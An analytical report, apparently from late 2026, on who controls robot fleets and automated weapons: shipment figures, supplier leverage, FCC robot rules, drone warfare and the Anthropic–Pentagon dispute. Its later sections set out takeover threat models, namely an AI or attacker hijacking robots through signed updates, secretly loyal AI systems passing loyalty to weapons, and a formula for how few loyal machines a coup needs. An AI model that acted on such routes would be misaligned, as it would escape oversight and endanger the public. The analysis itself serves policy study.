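Estimates of global humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The lowest is from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm (reported by WAM, 2026), and Counterpoint Research's is slightly higher (reported by The Standard, 2026). The highest is from the head of a Chinese industry body, reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026, China Economic Net).

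| Who counted | World shipments, January–June 2026 | Chinese share | Agibot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | over 97% | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 86% for the top five firms, all Chinese | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| Chinese industry body | about 41,000 (implied by over 40,000 for China) | 97% | not given | not given |

The industry body did not disclose its method, so any explanation is partly a guess. Some counts may include robots that have left the factory but not reached a paying customer. According to its listing prospectus, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215. The gap between the numbers built and sold is under 10%, far too small to explain a twofold difference.

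Analysts also miss some robots. According to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), the consultancy Omdia credited Unitree with 4,200 humanoids in 2025. That is about a quarter fewer than the company's own figure. If Counterpoint missed the same share of every firm's robots, correcting for this would raise its count to about 29,000, still well short of 40,000.

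The rest of the difference probably comes from small makers and differing definitions of a humanoid. China has more than 140 humanoid makers (Liu 2026, *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*). Outside the two leaders, Counterpoint counts only about 5,000 robots, while the industry body's total would require more than 23,000. Including machines with arms on a wheeled base, or knee-high models for schools, could account for many of the extra robots. An industry body also has a reason to prefer the larger number.

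The disagreement does not affect who makes the robots, because the lowest and highest counts both give China about 97%.

### How many of them work

Few humanoids seem to do paid production work, and nobody publishes a reliable number. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses took more than 70% of shipments, up from about half the year before. Counterpoint expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment, performance, research and data production over the next five years, which implies that they are still behind. Both could be right if Smart Analytics Global's "commercial" category includes robots that dance in shopping centres or that people steer by remote control to record training data.

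Reported factory use is limited. UBTECH, the third-largest maker in 2025, has had teams of robots sort, assemble and inspect parts on trial production lines. Chinese robots in the United States are used almost only for entertainment and research, according to Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots* (2026).

The 40,000 robots in the largest count could do the work of at most 25,000 people on eight-hour shifts, assuming they all worked 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed. Foxconn's iPhone plant in Zhengzhou has employed around 200,000 people at its busiest.

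### How few robots the AI developers have

The companies with the best models make hardly any robots. OpenAI reportedly reopened its robotics division in early 2025, according to CSET, but neither it nor Anthropic sells robots. The American humanoid makers Tesla, Figure and Agility each shipped between 150 and 500 robots in 2025, according to Omdia. Chan (2026) compares Chinese and American shipments in *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025*. Tesla comes closest to being an exception because Elon Musk runs both it and xAI, which develops the Grok models.

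Two large technology groups control big fleets of other kinds of robot. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Waymo, which runs a few thousand driverless taxis. Amazon reports a million robots in its warehouses, most of them low wheeled machines that carry shelves or carts. For comparison, in 2025 makers worldwide sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, a category that includes warehouse vehicles and cleaning machines, according to IFR (2026). Amazon also trains AI models, though not the leading ones, and has invested heavily in Anthropic.

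An AI developer that wanted a humanoid workforce in 2026 would therefore have to buy the robots, most likely from a Chinese company. It could still have power over robots it did not own if it supplied the software that ran them.

### Seven layers of control

A deployed robot fleet depends on several parties, any of whom could withdraw. A party has leverage if the fleet would stop working before anyone could replace that party. The table applies this test to a fleet of mobile, AI-driven robots like today's. The times are rough estimates, and contracts or a war could change them a great deal.

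| Layer | Usual holder | What the holder could stop | How soon work would stop | How soon others could replace the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | The buyer or a leasing firm | Sale, relocation and lawful use | Weeks or months, through a court | Days by emergency decree, years by lawsuit |
| Physical possession | Staff and guards at the site | Everything on the site | Seconds | Hours, with police or soldiers |
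| Steering model | The robot maker or an AI developer | Any task that needs the model | About a second if the model runs remotely; not at all if it runs on board | Weeks to months, with worse results |
| Computing power | A cloud company, or whoever owns the chips | Remote models, and the training of new ones | Seconds for a cloud service | Days for another cloud, a year or more for advanced chips |
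| Update channel | Usually the robot maker | Every robot of that make at once | Minutes to hours | Weeks to months, if engineers can break the locks |
| Spare parts | The maker and its suppliers | Repairs | Months for humanoids, years for factory arms | A year or more |
| State power | The government where the robots or suppliers are | Imports, sales, use, and the suppliers themselves | The same day, inside its borders | Only by changing the government or moving abroad |

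The firm that uses a robot may not own it. In 2024 Agility agreed to lease its Digit humanoids to the logistics company GXO, so GXO possessed the robots while Agility still owned them. In a dispute over their return, legal ownership would help Agility only if a court ordered GXO to give the robots back and someone enforced the order by removing them.

Possession is the strongest of the seven layers over a short period, since anyone near a robot can switch it off, unplug its charger or lock the door. It gives nearly complete control of most of the 5 million factory robots, which run from a control box beside the machine and need no outside model. On newer machines, possession without the software may be worth much less. In 2022 Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found that a remote lock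 kept it from starting, though they could still sell it for parts.

A supplier's control over a robot fleet depends largely on where the model runs. If a model such as π0.7 ran in a distant data centre, a robot would run out of instructions about a second after losing the connection. But at two bytes per parameter, π0.7 takes up about 10 gigabytes, so it fits on a single graphics card in or beside the robot. An owner with a copy on site could keep the robots running after the supplier cut off service, and would lose only later improvements.

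The owner could also switch to a model that anyone can download, such as GR00T or π0.5. π0.5's weak results in the *LM-X* tests suggest that the robots would be less reliable, at least for a while. That might be acceptable in a warehouse, but probably not on a production line that stops at every error.

Chip sellers have less control after delivery, because a chip already in a robot keeps working. But Unitree plans to use an Nvidia Blackwell chip as the brain of one of its robots, according to The Standard's *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI buildout*. Washington could therefore delay the next generation of robots by stopping exports of new chips.

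Most modern devices accept new software only if it carries a digital signature made with the manufacturer's secret key. Whoever holds that key can remotely change the behaviour of every robot of the same make at once. RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

They reason that a robot becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful. Someone who hijacks a robot vacuum cleaner can do little with it, but a robot that can walk, use its hands and run a powerful AI on board could do nearly everything for an intruder that it does for its owner. In their worst case, an enemy state or an AI acting for itself takes over robots and vehicles across the United States. Some carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while others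 block the roads to stop fire engines. There might be too few trained people to rebuild, because robots would by then do many repairs.

No experiment supports this argument about what could happen, and it assumes AI and robots that do not yet exist. But the weakness it relies on is real. In 2026 a remote intruder used a security flaw to reach thousands of foreign-made household robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The flaw exposed camera images and room maps. Robots that share software also share its flaws, so the intruder did not have to break into each home separately.

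Today's humanoid robots would be of little use as an army to someone who hijacked them, because only a few tens of thousands exist, they need charging after a few hours, and people control the chargers. People can also recover machines that they can reach. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and recovery took days, largely because technicians had to restart many of the machines in person. A robot fleet that needed the same kind of repair would stay down if no technicians could reach it.

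Vermeer and colleagues at RAND suggest that robots could accept updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and ignore all wireless signals except an encrypted line to a human controller. Regulators could also require a remote shutdown signal and ban robots with the riskiest combinations of abilities from sensitive places. The researchers concede that most, if not all, of these restrictions have an economic cost. A universal shutdown signal would also create a new risk, because anyone who controls or steals it could stop everybody's robots. Onboard computing frees an owner from the supplier's data centre, but it also lets a hijacked robot keep acting after someone cuts its connection.

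**Spare parts.** Withholding spare parts disables robots slowly. A factory arm lasts a decade or more with maintenance, but humanoids wear out faster. A humanoid working 20 hours a day would match the total running time of Figure's BMW trial in about nine weeks. Forearms were the weak point in that trial, so an owner who couldn't get new ones might lose much of its fleet within a year, though it could delay this by taking parts from broken robots.

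Replacing a parts supplier would be slow as long as robot makers share so few standard parts. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and magnets containing them. The next month, Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets. Musk told investors that the controls had affected Tesla's humanoid robot.

Software can also limit who can service a machine. In Poland, several trains made by Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired hackers, who got the trains running again within a few months and said they had found locks in the software. Newag denies installing the locks.

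### What a government can ban or seize

The clearest recent use of state power over robots came on 28 July 2026, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) issued a public notice adding "all foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its "Covered List" of equipment it may not approve. Almost every device with a radio needs FCC approval before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. The notice covers robots from every foreign country, although the press mostly described a ban on Chinese robots. The FCC acted after a group of government agencies convened by the White House found that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" such robots or use them to watch Americans.

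Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out how the rule works:

- It covers robots that move along the ground at a distance from a human operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds, and have a sensor, a data connection and controlling software. Humanoids, four-legged robots, warehouse vehicles and many household robots qualify.
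- It leaves out fixed industrial robots. Cars and drones are also outside it, though other rules restrict foreign ones.
- A robot counts as foreign unless a company makes it in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries do not count towards the total.
- Only the Department of War can grant an exemption. Applicants must commit to American hiring, floor space and investment, and the department's decision is final.

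The ban applies to new models. In a fact sheet issued the same day, the FCC (2026) says that people can keep the robots they have, shops can keep selling models already approved, and the rule does not affect federal purchases. The FCC could also revoke existing approvals, according to the Reuters report in The Standard, but it has not done so for robots.

The rules do affect robots already in use, through their updates and parts. Sidley notes that under the FCC's earlier rules, listing a robot would have made even a security patch unlawful. The FCC waived this restriction the same day for protective software updates, until at least January 2029, but the waiver does not cover hardware changes. In early November the agency allowed hardware modifications to an already approved robot for the first time, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). This permission probably went to Intel,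 since TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots. If so, Intel needed the US government's permission before anyone could modify robots in its factories.

The exemptions granted so far suggest that China is the real target. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists seven robot makers that had received one by late October. They include Sweden's Husqvarna and South Korea's T-Robotics, and none is Chinese. Congress may go further against Chinese humanoids. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*.

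The ban will probably do little harm to Chinese makers. Omdia's analyst Lian Jye Su expects a "minimal" effect, since many of them already look to Europe first. It may hurt American developers more in the short run, because they rely heavily on Chinese robots to develop their AI, as Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) reports. But the government acted while few Chinese humanoids worked in American factories, when a ban disrupts least. It is uncertain whether American production will fill the gap. Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) describes an October proclamation by President Trump that orders trade talks on robots and mentions possible tariffs and investment incentives but sets neither.

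The rule also leaves a gap in its coverage of AI models. Its definition of a robot includes AI model weights, but the test for "foreign" depends only on where a company makes the robot and what its parts cost. A robot built in Ohio from American parts but run by a Chinese model would apparently be legal. The Department of War asks about the origin of a robot's software only when a company applies for an exemption.

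A government can enforce a ban or a seizure only within its own borders. In one day in September 2025, the Dutch government gained legal power over major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands with a Chinese owner. But most of the firm's chips were packaged at its plant in Dongguan, China. China responded by blocking exports from that plant, and carmakers were soon running short. The Dutch suspended their order in November.

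### When the model supplier holds the fleet

A model supplier controls a robot fleet in practice if the robots cannot work without its servers or signed updates, no other model does the job nearly as well, and no government is able or willing to overrule it. The fleet's owner has control if it keeps the model weights on site, manages the updates itself and has a stock of parts. Most factory owners control their robots today because the robots barely use AI. Control will shift towards suppliers if factories adopt general-purpose robots that run on a subscription, as many office chatbots already do.

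The owner's government can usually overrule a domestic supplier. Police can arrest its managers, and a court can order them to hand over the signing key or keep the service running. The government can ban a foreign supplier's service but cannot compel the supplier to provide it. A German factory that runs Chinese robots with an American model could lose the use of them through a decision in Beijing or Washington, and the German government could do little except pay for substitutes. Countries that make neither robots nor leading models are the most exposed to such decisions.

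Being able to stop a fleet also gives a supplier much less power than being able to use it. A supplier that switches off a customer's robots gains leverage, but it earns nothing while they are idle, and the next customer will insist on a copy of the model weights. Using the robots against their owner would require secrecy until the last moment and enough time to act before someone shut them down. A supplier could probably try this only once, so the tactic is more useful for a sudden attack or a coup than for lasting control.

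One firm sometimes controls several layers. Amazon designs its own warehouse robots, writes their software, owns the buildings they work in and runs the cloud service that many other companies rent. Only a government could quickly stop Amazon's million robots from outside the company, but thousands of its employees could do so because they repair the machines, clear jams and hold the keys to the buildings.

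Physical automation would weaken that last check. If robots did the repairs and guarded the site, possession would depend on software too, and the person with the signing key could keep everyone else out. A court could still rule against that person, but enforcing the ruling would require human police willing and able to get past the robots.

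## Automated weapons and the supplies and repairs they need

Whether human police or soldiers could get past a fleet of guard robots depends on how much of the work of police and soldiers machines have taken over. Ukraine and Russia have automated more of their fighting than any other countries, yet neither army could fight for long without people. The table divides an armed force into seven functions and shows which work people and machines did in that war in late 2026.

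| Function | Work that machines did | Work that people did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Drones filmed the front, and software picked out vehicles and soldiers | Flew many of the drones and checked what the software found |
| Deciding | Software ranked targets | Chose nearly all of them |
| Striking | Drones made most of Ukraine's strikes | Prepared, launched and usually steered the drones |
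| Holding ground | A few armed robots guarded positions | Took and held nearly all ground |
| Moving supplies | Ground robots covered the last few kilometres | Steered and loaded the robots, and drove lorries behind them |
| Repairing | Almost nothing | Almost everything |
| Replacing losses | Factory machines made parts | Assembled, tested and armed the weapons |

### Finding and striking targets

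Drones accounted for about 60% of Ukraine's strikes in late 2025, according to figures from its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, in Világgazdaság's *Új fegyver születik* (2025). That November they flew more than 304,000 missions and hit or destroyed about 81,500 targets. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to reach 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by video from an onboard camera, usually until the drone hits its target and explodes. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman, expects Ukraine to make 8–9 million of these in 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

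These claims come from one side in a war, but the defence ministry's purchases have also grown fast. By October it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). The commander of Ukraine's drone forces claims that his units alone caused 20,002 Russian casualties in November 2026 (UA.News, *Unmanned aerial systems killed more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November*, 2026). Units earn points for recorded hits and can spend them on equipment, which gives them an incentive to overcount.

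Russia had only one drone unit larger than a company in early 2022, according to Defence24's *Putin's last chance?*. It now makes thousands of long-range Geran drones a month, but estimates of the number vary:

- Ukrainian military intelligence estimated output in August 2026 at about 5,800 a month, or roughly 70,000 a year, according to LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026).
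- The same article cites a Politico figure of 36,000 a year.
- Ukrainian intelligence also says that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year, as Katola reports in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026). An order is a plan, so this does not contradict the lower figures for output.

Russia saves up its Geran attack drones and launches 600–1,000 in a day, then drops to 150–200 a day while it rebuilds its stock. Intelligence officials put that stock at about 6,200 in August, enough for six to ten of the largest attacks. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives a higher count that covers only the older piston-engined models.

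All these drones need people. An FPV crew typically has a pilot, a navigator and one or two others who prepare the drones and their explosives. If each crew flew ten missions a day, Ukraine's missions in November 2025 would have occupied about 1,000 crews, or 3,000 to 4,000 people. Larger aircraft need far more people each. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people, including mechanics and video analysts, to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours.

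A single operator could do more if the drones flew themselves. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 on a test in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. No real enemy was jamming or shooting at the swarm, and people still had to charge, load and launch the aircraft.

### How much the weapons decide for themselves

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains the three levels of human control that American policy distinguishes:

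- With a human **in the loop**, the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it.
- With a human **out of the loop**, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention once somebody has activated it. This is a fully autonomous weapon.

Human pilots fly most FPV drones, and radio jamming is the main reason to change that. Jammers often cut the link to the pilot in the last few hundred metres, but software that locks onto the target can finish the flight without it. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones and their crews could then do the work of eight or nine.

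Russia's Geran-4, which first flew in combat in May 2026, carries a camera and software that recognise and track ground targets near the end of the flight, according to LB.ua. Its autonomy depends on how Russia uses it. A human is still in the loop if a planner has already chosen a particular power station, but the drone chooses its own target if it searches an area for anything that looks like a power station.

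American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a human in the loop. A commander can meet that standard by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then works by itself. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that the Pentagon was using any leading AI company's model inside an autonomous weapon. AI plays a larger part in planning. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the American military says humans make the final decisions, but a person approving a target every few seconds would have little chance to check it or object.

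The United States has also been slow to buy drones in large numbers. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous drones within two years under its Replicator programme, but it reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline. Its current programme, Drone Dominance, aims to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones. One recent order was for 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company, little more than Ukraine makes in an hour by Zelensky's figure. China publishes less about its forces, though it showed uncrewed combat aircraft and underwater drones at a Beijing parade in September 2025. It also makes most of the parts in the small drones used by Russia and Ukraine.

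### Holding ground and moving supplies

Infantry still captures territory. Firsov says Russian assault groups used to have dozens of people and now often have only a few, because drones find and attack larger groups. Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade says a ground robot with a machine gun held one position for 45 days. But a soldier steered and fired it remotely, and a crew had to recharge and reload it about every two days.

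Ground robots have made much more progress with supplies. Russian drones now destroy most ordinary vehicles that come near the front, so Ukraine sends remote-controlled carts instead. These carts made 7,511 trips in January 2026 and 19,969 in July, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 trips in October. The monthly total has doubled about every four and a half months, though part of the growth may come from better records, since units earn points for each successful mission.

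The amounts are still small. A cart carries 200–300 kilograms, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). At 250 kilograms a trip, October's trips would have delivered about 250 tonnes a day across the whole front, roughly a dozen large lorry loads. Ukraine had ordered more than 22,000 of these robots by August. Even if only a quarter had reached the front by October, they would have averaged fewer than six trips each that month, so many must be breaking down, getting destroyed or standing idle. The defence ministry says it still needs trained operators.

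Behind the front, the same supplies pass through warehouses, ports and roads that mostly belong to civilian firms. These places are easier to automate because they are not under fire and their owners control the layout.

Warehouses are the most automated part of the supply chain. Private companies run most of them. Even Amazon, which has a million robots, needs people to clear jams, handle awkward goods and make repairs.

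**Port** automation varies by country. In Shanghai, a state-controlled company has run a terminal with driverless vehicles and remotely operated cranes since 2017. In the United States, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their new contract bars fully automated equipment until 2030, so a government that wanted to run those ports without workers before then would have to break the agreement.

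**Driverless trucks** work best on fixed routes. Mines have used them since 2008. In 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, then put an observer back in the seat after a few weeks at the truck maker's request. Without a driver, even a small problem such as a flat tyre means sending someone to the truck. American rules also require a driver to place warning triangles behind a truck that has stopped on the road, so Aurora had to ask regulators to accept flashing lights instead.

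A state at war could take over most of this equipment within its borders, but it would also need the people who load, fuel and repair it. Their strike in October 2024 shows how quickly a few of them can stop a large volume of goods.

### Why repair is the hardest function to automate

A factory robot can repeat a movement because the part arrives in the same place each time, but a mine damages each vehicle differently. The mechanic must work out what is broken, often by taking apart things that still work, and then free bent metal and seized bolts to reach it. The right spare part may be missing, and the mechanic may have to work at night in mud, with a drone overhead. Few of these situations recur often enough to provide training data, and many require working by touch. In Rivière and Denain's assessment, no robot had yet attempted even the much easier job of cabling a computer.

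Advanced weapons need especially large repair organisations. US government auditors found that only about 55% of the country's F-35 fighters were fit to fly a mission in March 2023, and blamed slow repairs and missing parts.

Cheap drones avoid much of this problem because they explode when used, so the army replaces them instead of repairing them. This shifts the work from mechanics to factory workers. LB.ua reports that Russia is expanding its Geran plant around the clock with extra workers, some from abroad. Ukrainian units still run workshops near the front, where technicians change radios and software as Russian jamming changes. Automating a drone army would therefore require automating its factories and workshops too, or stockpiling enough drones to do without them for a while.

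### Why a refusal by soldiers matters

Mechanics and factory workers can stop a war effort over weeks or months, while soldiers can stop a coup within hours. In Manila in February 1986, marines declined to drive through crowds protecting rebel officers, a helicopter unit defected, and President Marcos fled within days.

Soldiers can protect a country by refusing orders only if enough of them refuse together and the ruler has no willing replacements. In Beijing in May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the army replaced him and other units carried out the order.

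Automated weapons could supply those replacements, because a machine disobeys only if its designers make it able to. Forethought notes that today's military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators responsible for obeying the law. Without those operators, somebody has to decide whether the weapons should refuse illegal orders. People may not trust a machine to judge unclear cases. A plotter with a better AI model could also use it to search for a legal argument that the weapons' software would accept but a human officer would dismiss as absurd.

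Soldiers also commit atrocities under orders, and a force of machines designed never to fire on civilians might protect people better than many armies have. But a single person might be able to remove that limit from every machine at once, and nobody can do that to an army of human beings.

### Four ways to seize power with military AI

Forethought describes four routes to a coup that would not depend on human soldiers:

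- **A flawed command structure.** The military builds its robots to obey one person, such as the head of state. Presidents already have formal authority over armed forces in many countries, so the arrangement could look legitimate. A war or crisis could also rush it through without proper checks.
- **Secret loyalty.** AI systems that already have a hidden loyalty pass it on to the robots they help to design. If one company is far ahead, it may be the only one able to inspect its own work.
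- **Hacking.** An attacker disables some of the military's machines and takes over others, most easily if a rushed programme has given most of them the same software.
- **A secret build-out.** A small group uses AI and automated factories to design and make its own weapons.

The first three routes require a military that has already deployed capable autonomous weapons on a large scale. Ukraine's military is not close to this, because its drones still need pilots and loaders. The build-out route instead requires automated factories, which don't exist either.

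### How much of a force would need to be automated

Forethought argues that a small part of the armed forces could be enough for a coup, because coups have succeeded with very few soldiers. It cites 150 in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. The Gabon case is weaker evidence, since French paratroopers reversed that coup within about two days.

In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why a small force can be enough for a coup. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army supports them. Soldiers who dislike the plot may still go along if they cannot tell what the others will do. Davidson thinks a plotter would need only about 10% of a country's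 military AI systems to be secretly loyal, if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the passive majority. Suppose a share *a* of the force consists of machines loyal to the plotter, and a share *r* of everyone else fights back in time. If each machine is worth *k* human soldiers, the machines are stronger when

```
a × k > r × (1 − a),   which means   a > r / (r + k)
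```

| Share of the others who fight back | Machines needed if each equals one soldier | Machines needed if each equals three soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 9% | 3% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% |

The formula leaves out surprise, location and the quality of commanders, all of which matter in a coup. It does imply that soldiers can't stop a coup just by refusing to take part once the plotter has loyal machines. If they stay in barracks, *r* is zero and even a tiny force wins. They would have to fight, which is much harder to ask of them than disobedience.

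Holding a country after a coup may take more forces than the coup itself. A common military rule of thumb, drawn from past occupations, is 20 troops or police for every 1,000 people when part of the population is resisting. For the United States that is about 6.8 million, five times its active-duty force. Even the largest count of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 was about 41,000. Most rulers manage with fewer people because most citizens obey, so the rule applies only to open resistance.

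A partly automated force also depends on its supplies. A plotter whose robots could fight but not repair themselves could use them only until the batteries, ammunition and spare parts ran out. That might take weeks, which is longer than most coups last. After that, the plotter would need mechanics and dockers who were willing to work. Their refusal is therefore a better defence against a long dictatorship than against a coup, and it fails if the public has given up before the supplies run out.

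### Could a private company build its own force?

Apart from employees who might talk, a company building its own arsenal today would face practical obstacles. Suppose it wanted 10,000 small attack drones.

A company could buy the drones or their parts openly, because hobby and delivery aircraft use the same motors, batteries and cameras. Explosives are harder to get. At 1.5 kilograms each, 10,000 warheads would need about 15 tonnes. American explosives manufacturers need a federal licence and must keep records, and one plant in Tennessee makes most of the high explosive that the US military uses. A company could try to make its own, but it would need chemicals, specialists and a workplace that can survive an accident. It would also need somewhere to test, and neighbours would hear the explosions and satellites could photograph the craters. Private firms in the United States cannot legally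 test against radio jamming without permission.

The historical record is mixed on whether the authorities would notice a private group building up weapons. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought a Russian military helicopter, built a nerve gas plant and tried to manufacture a thousand rifles. Neighbours complained of fumes, but police held back for months, and the cult killed people with sarin in 1994 and again on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its rifle project produced almost nothing usable, and it never built an army.

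States have done better at secret preparation. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones at several air bases from lorries inside Russia, after about 18 months of planning that Russia did not discover. A skilled organisation can clearly assemble a force of that size in secret. But those drones only had to destroy aircraft in a single attack, whereas a coup would need drones that could keep control of a capital.

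A licensed arms maker would face far fewer obstacles than an AI company starting from nothing, because it already has legal access to explosives, test ranges and production lines. Military inspectors and customers visit its plants, but they expect to see weapons there. An AI developer that bought such a firm, or supplied all of its software, would have a more plausible route than one that hid a factory, though thousands of employees would still have to keep quiet.

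The Wagner mutiny in Russia is the closest modern example of a private force turning on its state. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries took over a military headquarters in Rostov and drove towards Moscow. Few soldiers tried to stop them, but he called it off within a day. His company had grown large because the Russian government funded and armed it, and he had spent months complaining that the defence ministry was withholding shells. A developer would escape that dependence only if it could make its own ammunition without its workers objecting, which again requires automated factories that don't exist.

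### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company might also use its position to prevent a military use rather than to seize power, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had given contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It then asked for permission to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

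On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons cannot be trusted to show the judgment of professional troops. He did not rule them out permanently, because he thought they might prove critical for national defence. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers without disruption.

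Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put its limits both in the contract and in safeguards built into Claude. A contract gives a supplier grounds to sue, but a trained refusal stops the work immediately, which turned out to be the government's strongest argument.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. If so, the two sides disagreed less about the weapons than about who sets the limit. Todd Blanche, writing for the Justice Department, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News.

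On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to label the company a "supply-chain risk". According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled its contracts, began removing Claude and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, but required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months.

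Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled in its favour in August over the government's broader restrictions, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's ban by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in limits had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, so officials could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

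The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned several similar rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

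So far the dispute suggests that a supplier can refuse to let a military use its model for a particular purpose, but cannot stop the military from pursuing that purpose, since the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* permits use for all lawful purposes and bars the model from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it can change that part of the limit. OpenAI's technical protection is firmer. It provides the model only through the cloud, with its own safety checks, and not on devices such as drones, which could lose their connection.

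A veto would also have had little effect on the weapons already in use. A Geran-4 finds its target with specialised software and doesn't need a chatbot. Anthropic had more influence over intelligence analysis and planning, where its model was already in wide use and the Pentagon needed months to replace it. A company that wanted to obstruct the government could have tried to exploit those months, but Anthropic offered to help with the handover.

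Refusal was expensive for Anthropic but did not ruin it. The company says it lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), though no court has confirmed the amount. On 19 November it listed its shares on the stock exchange and raised $81.3 billion. A smaller supplier with mostly military customers would find it much harder to refuse.

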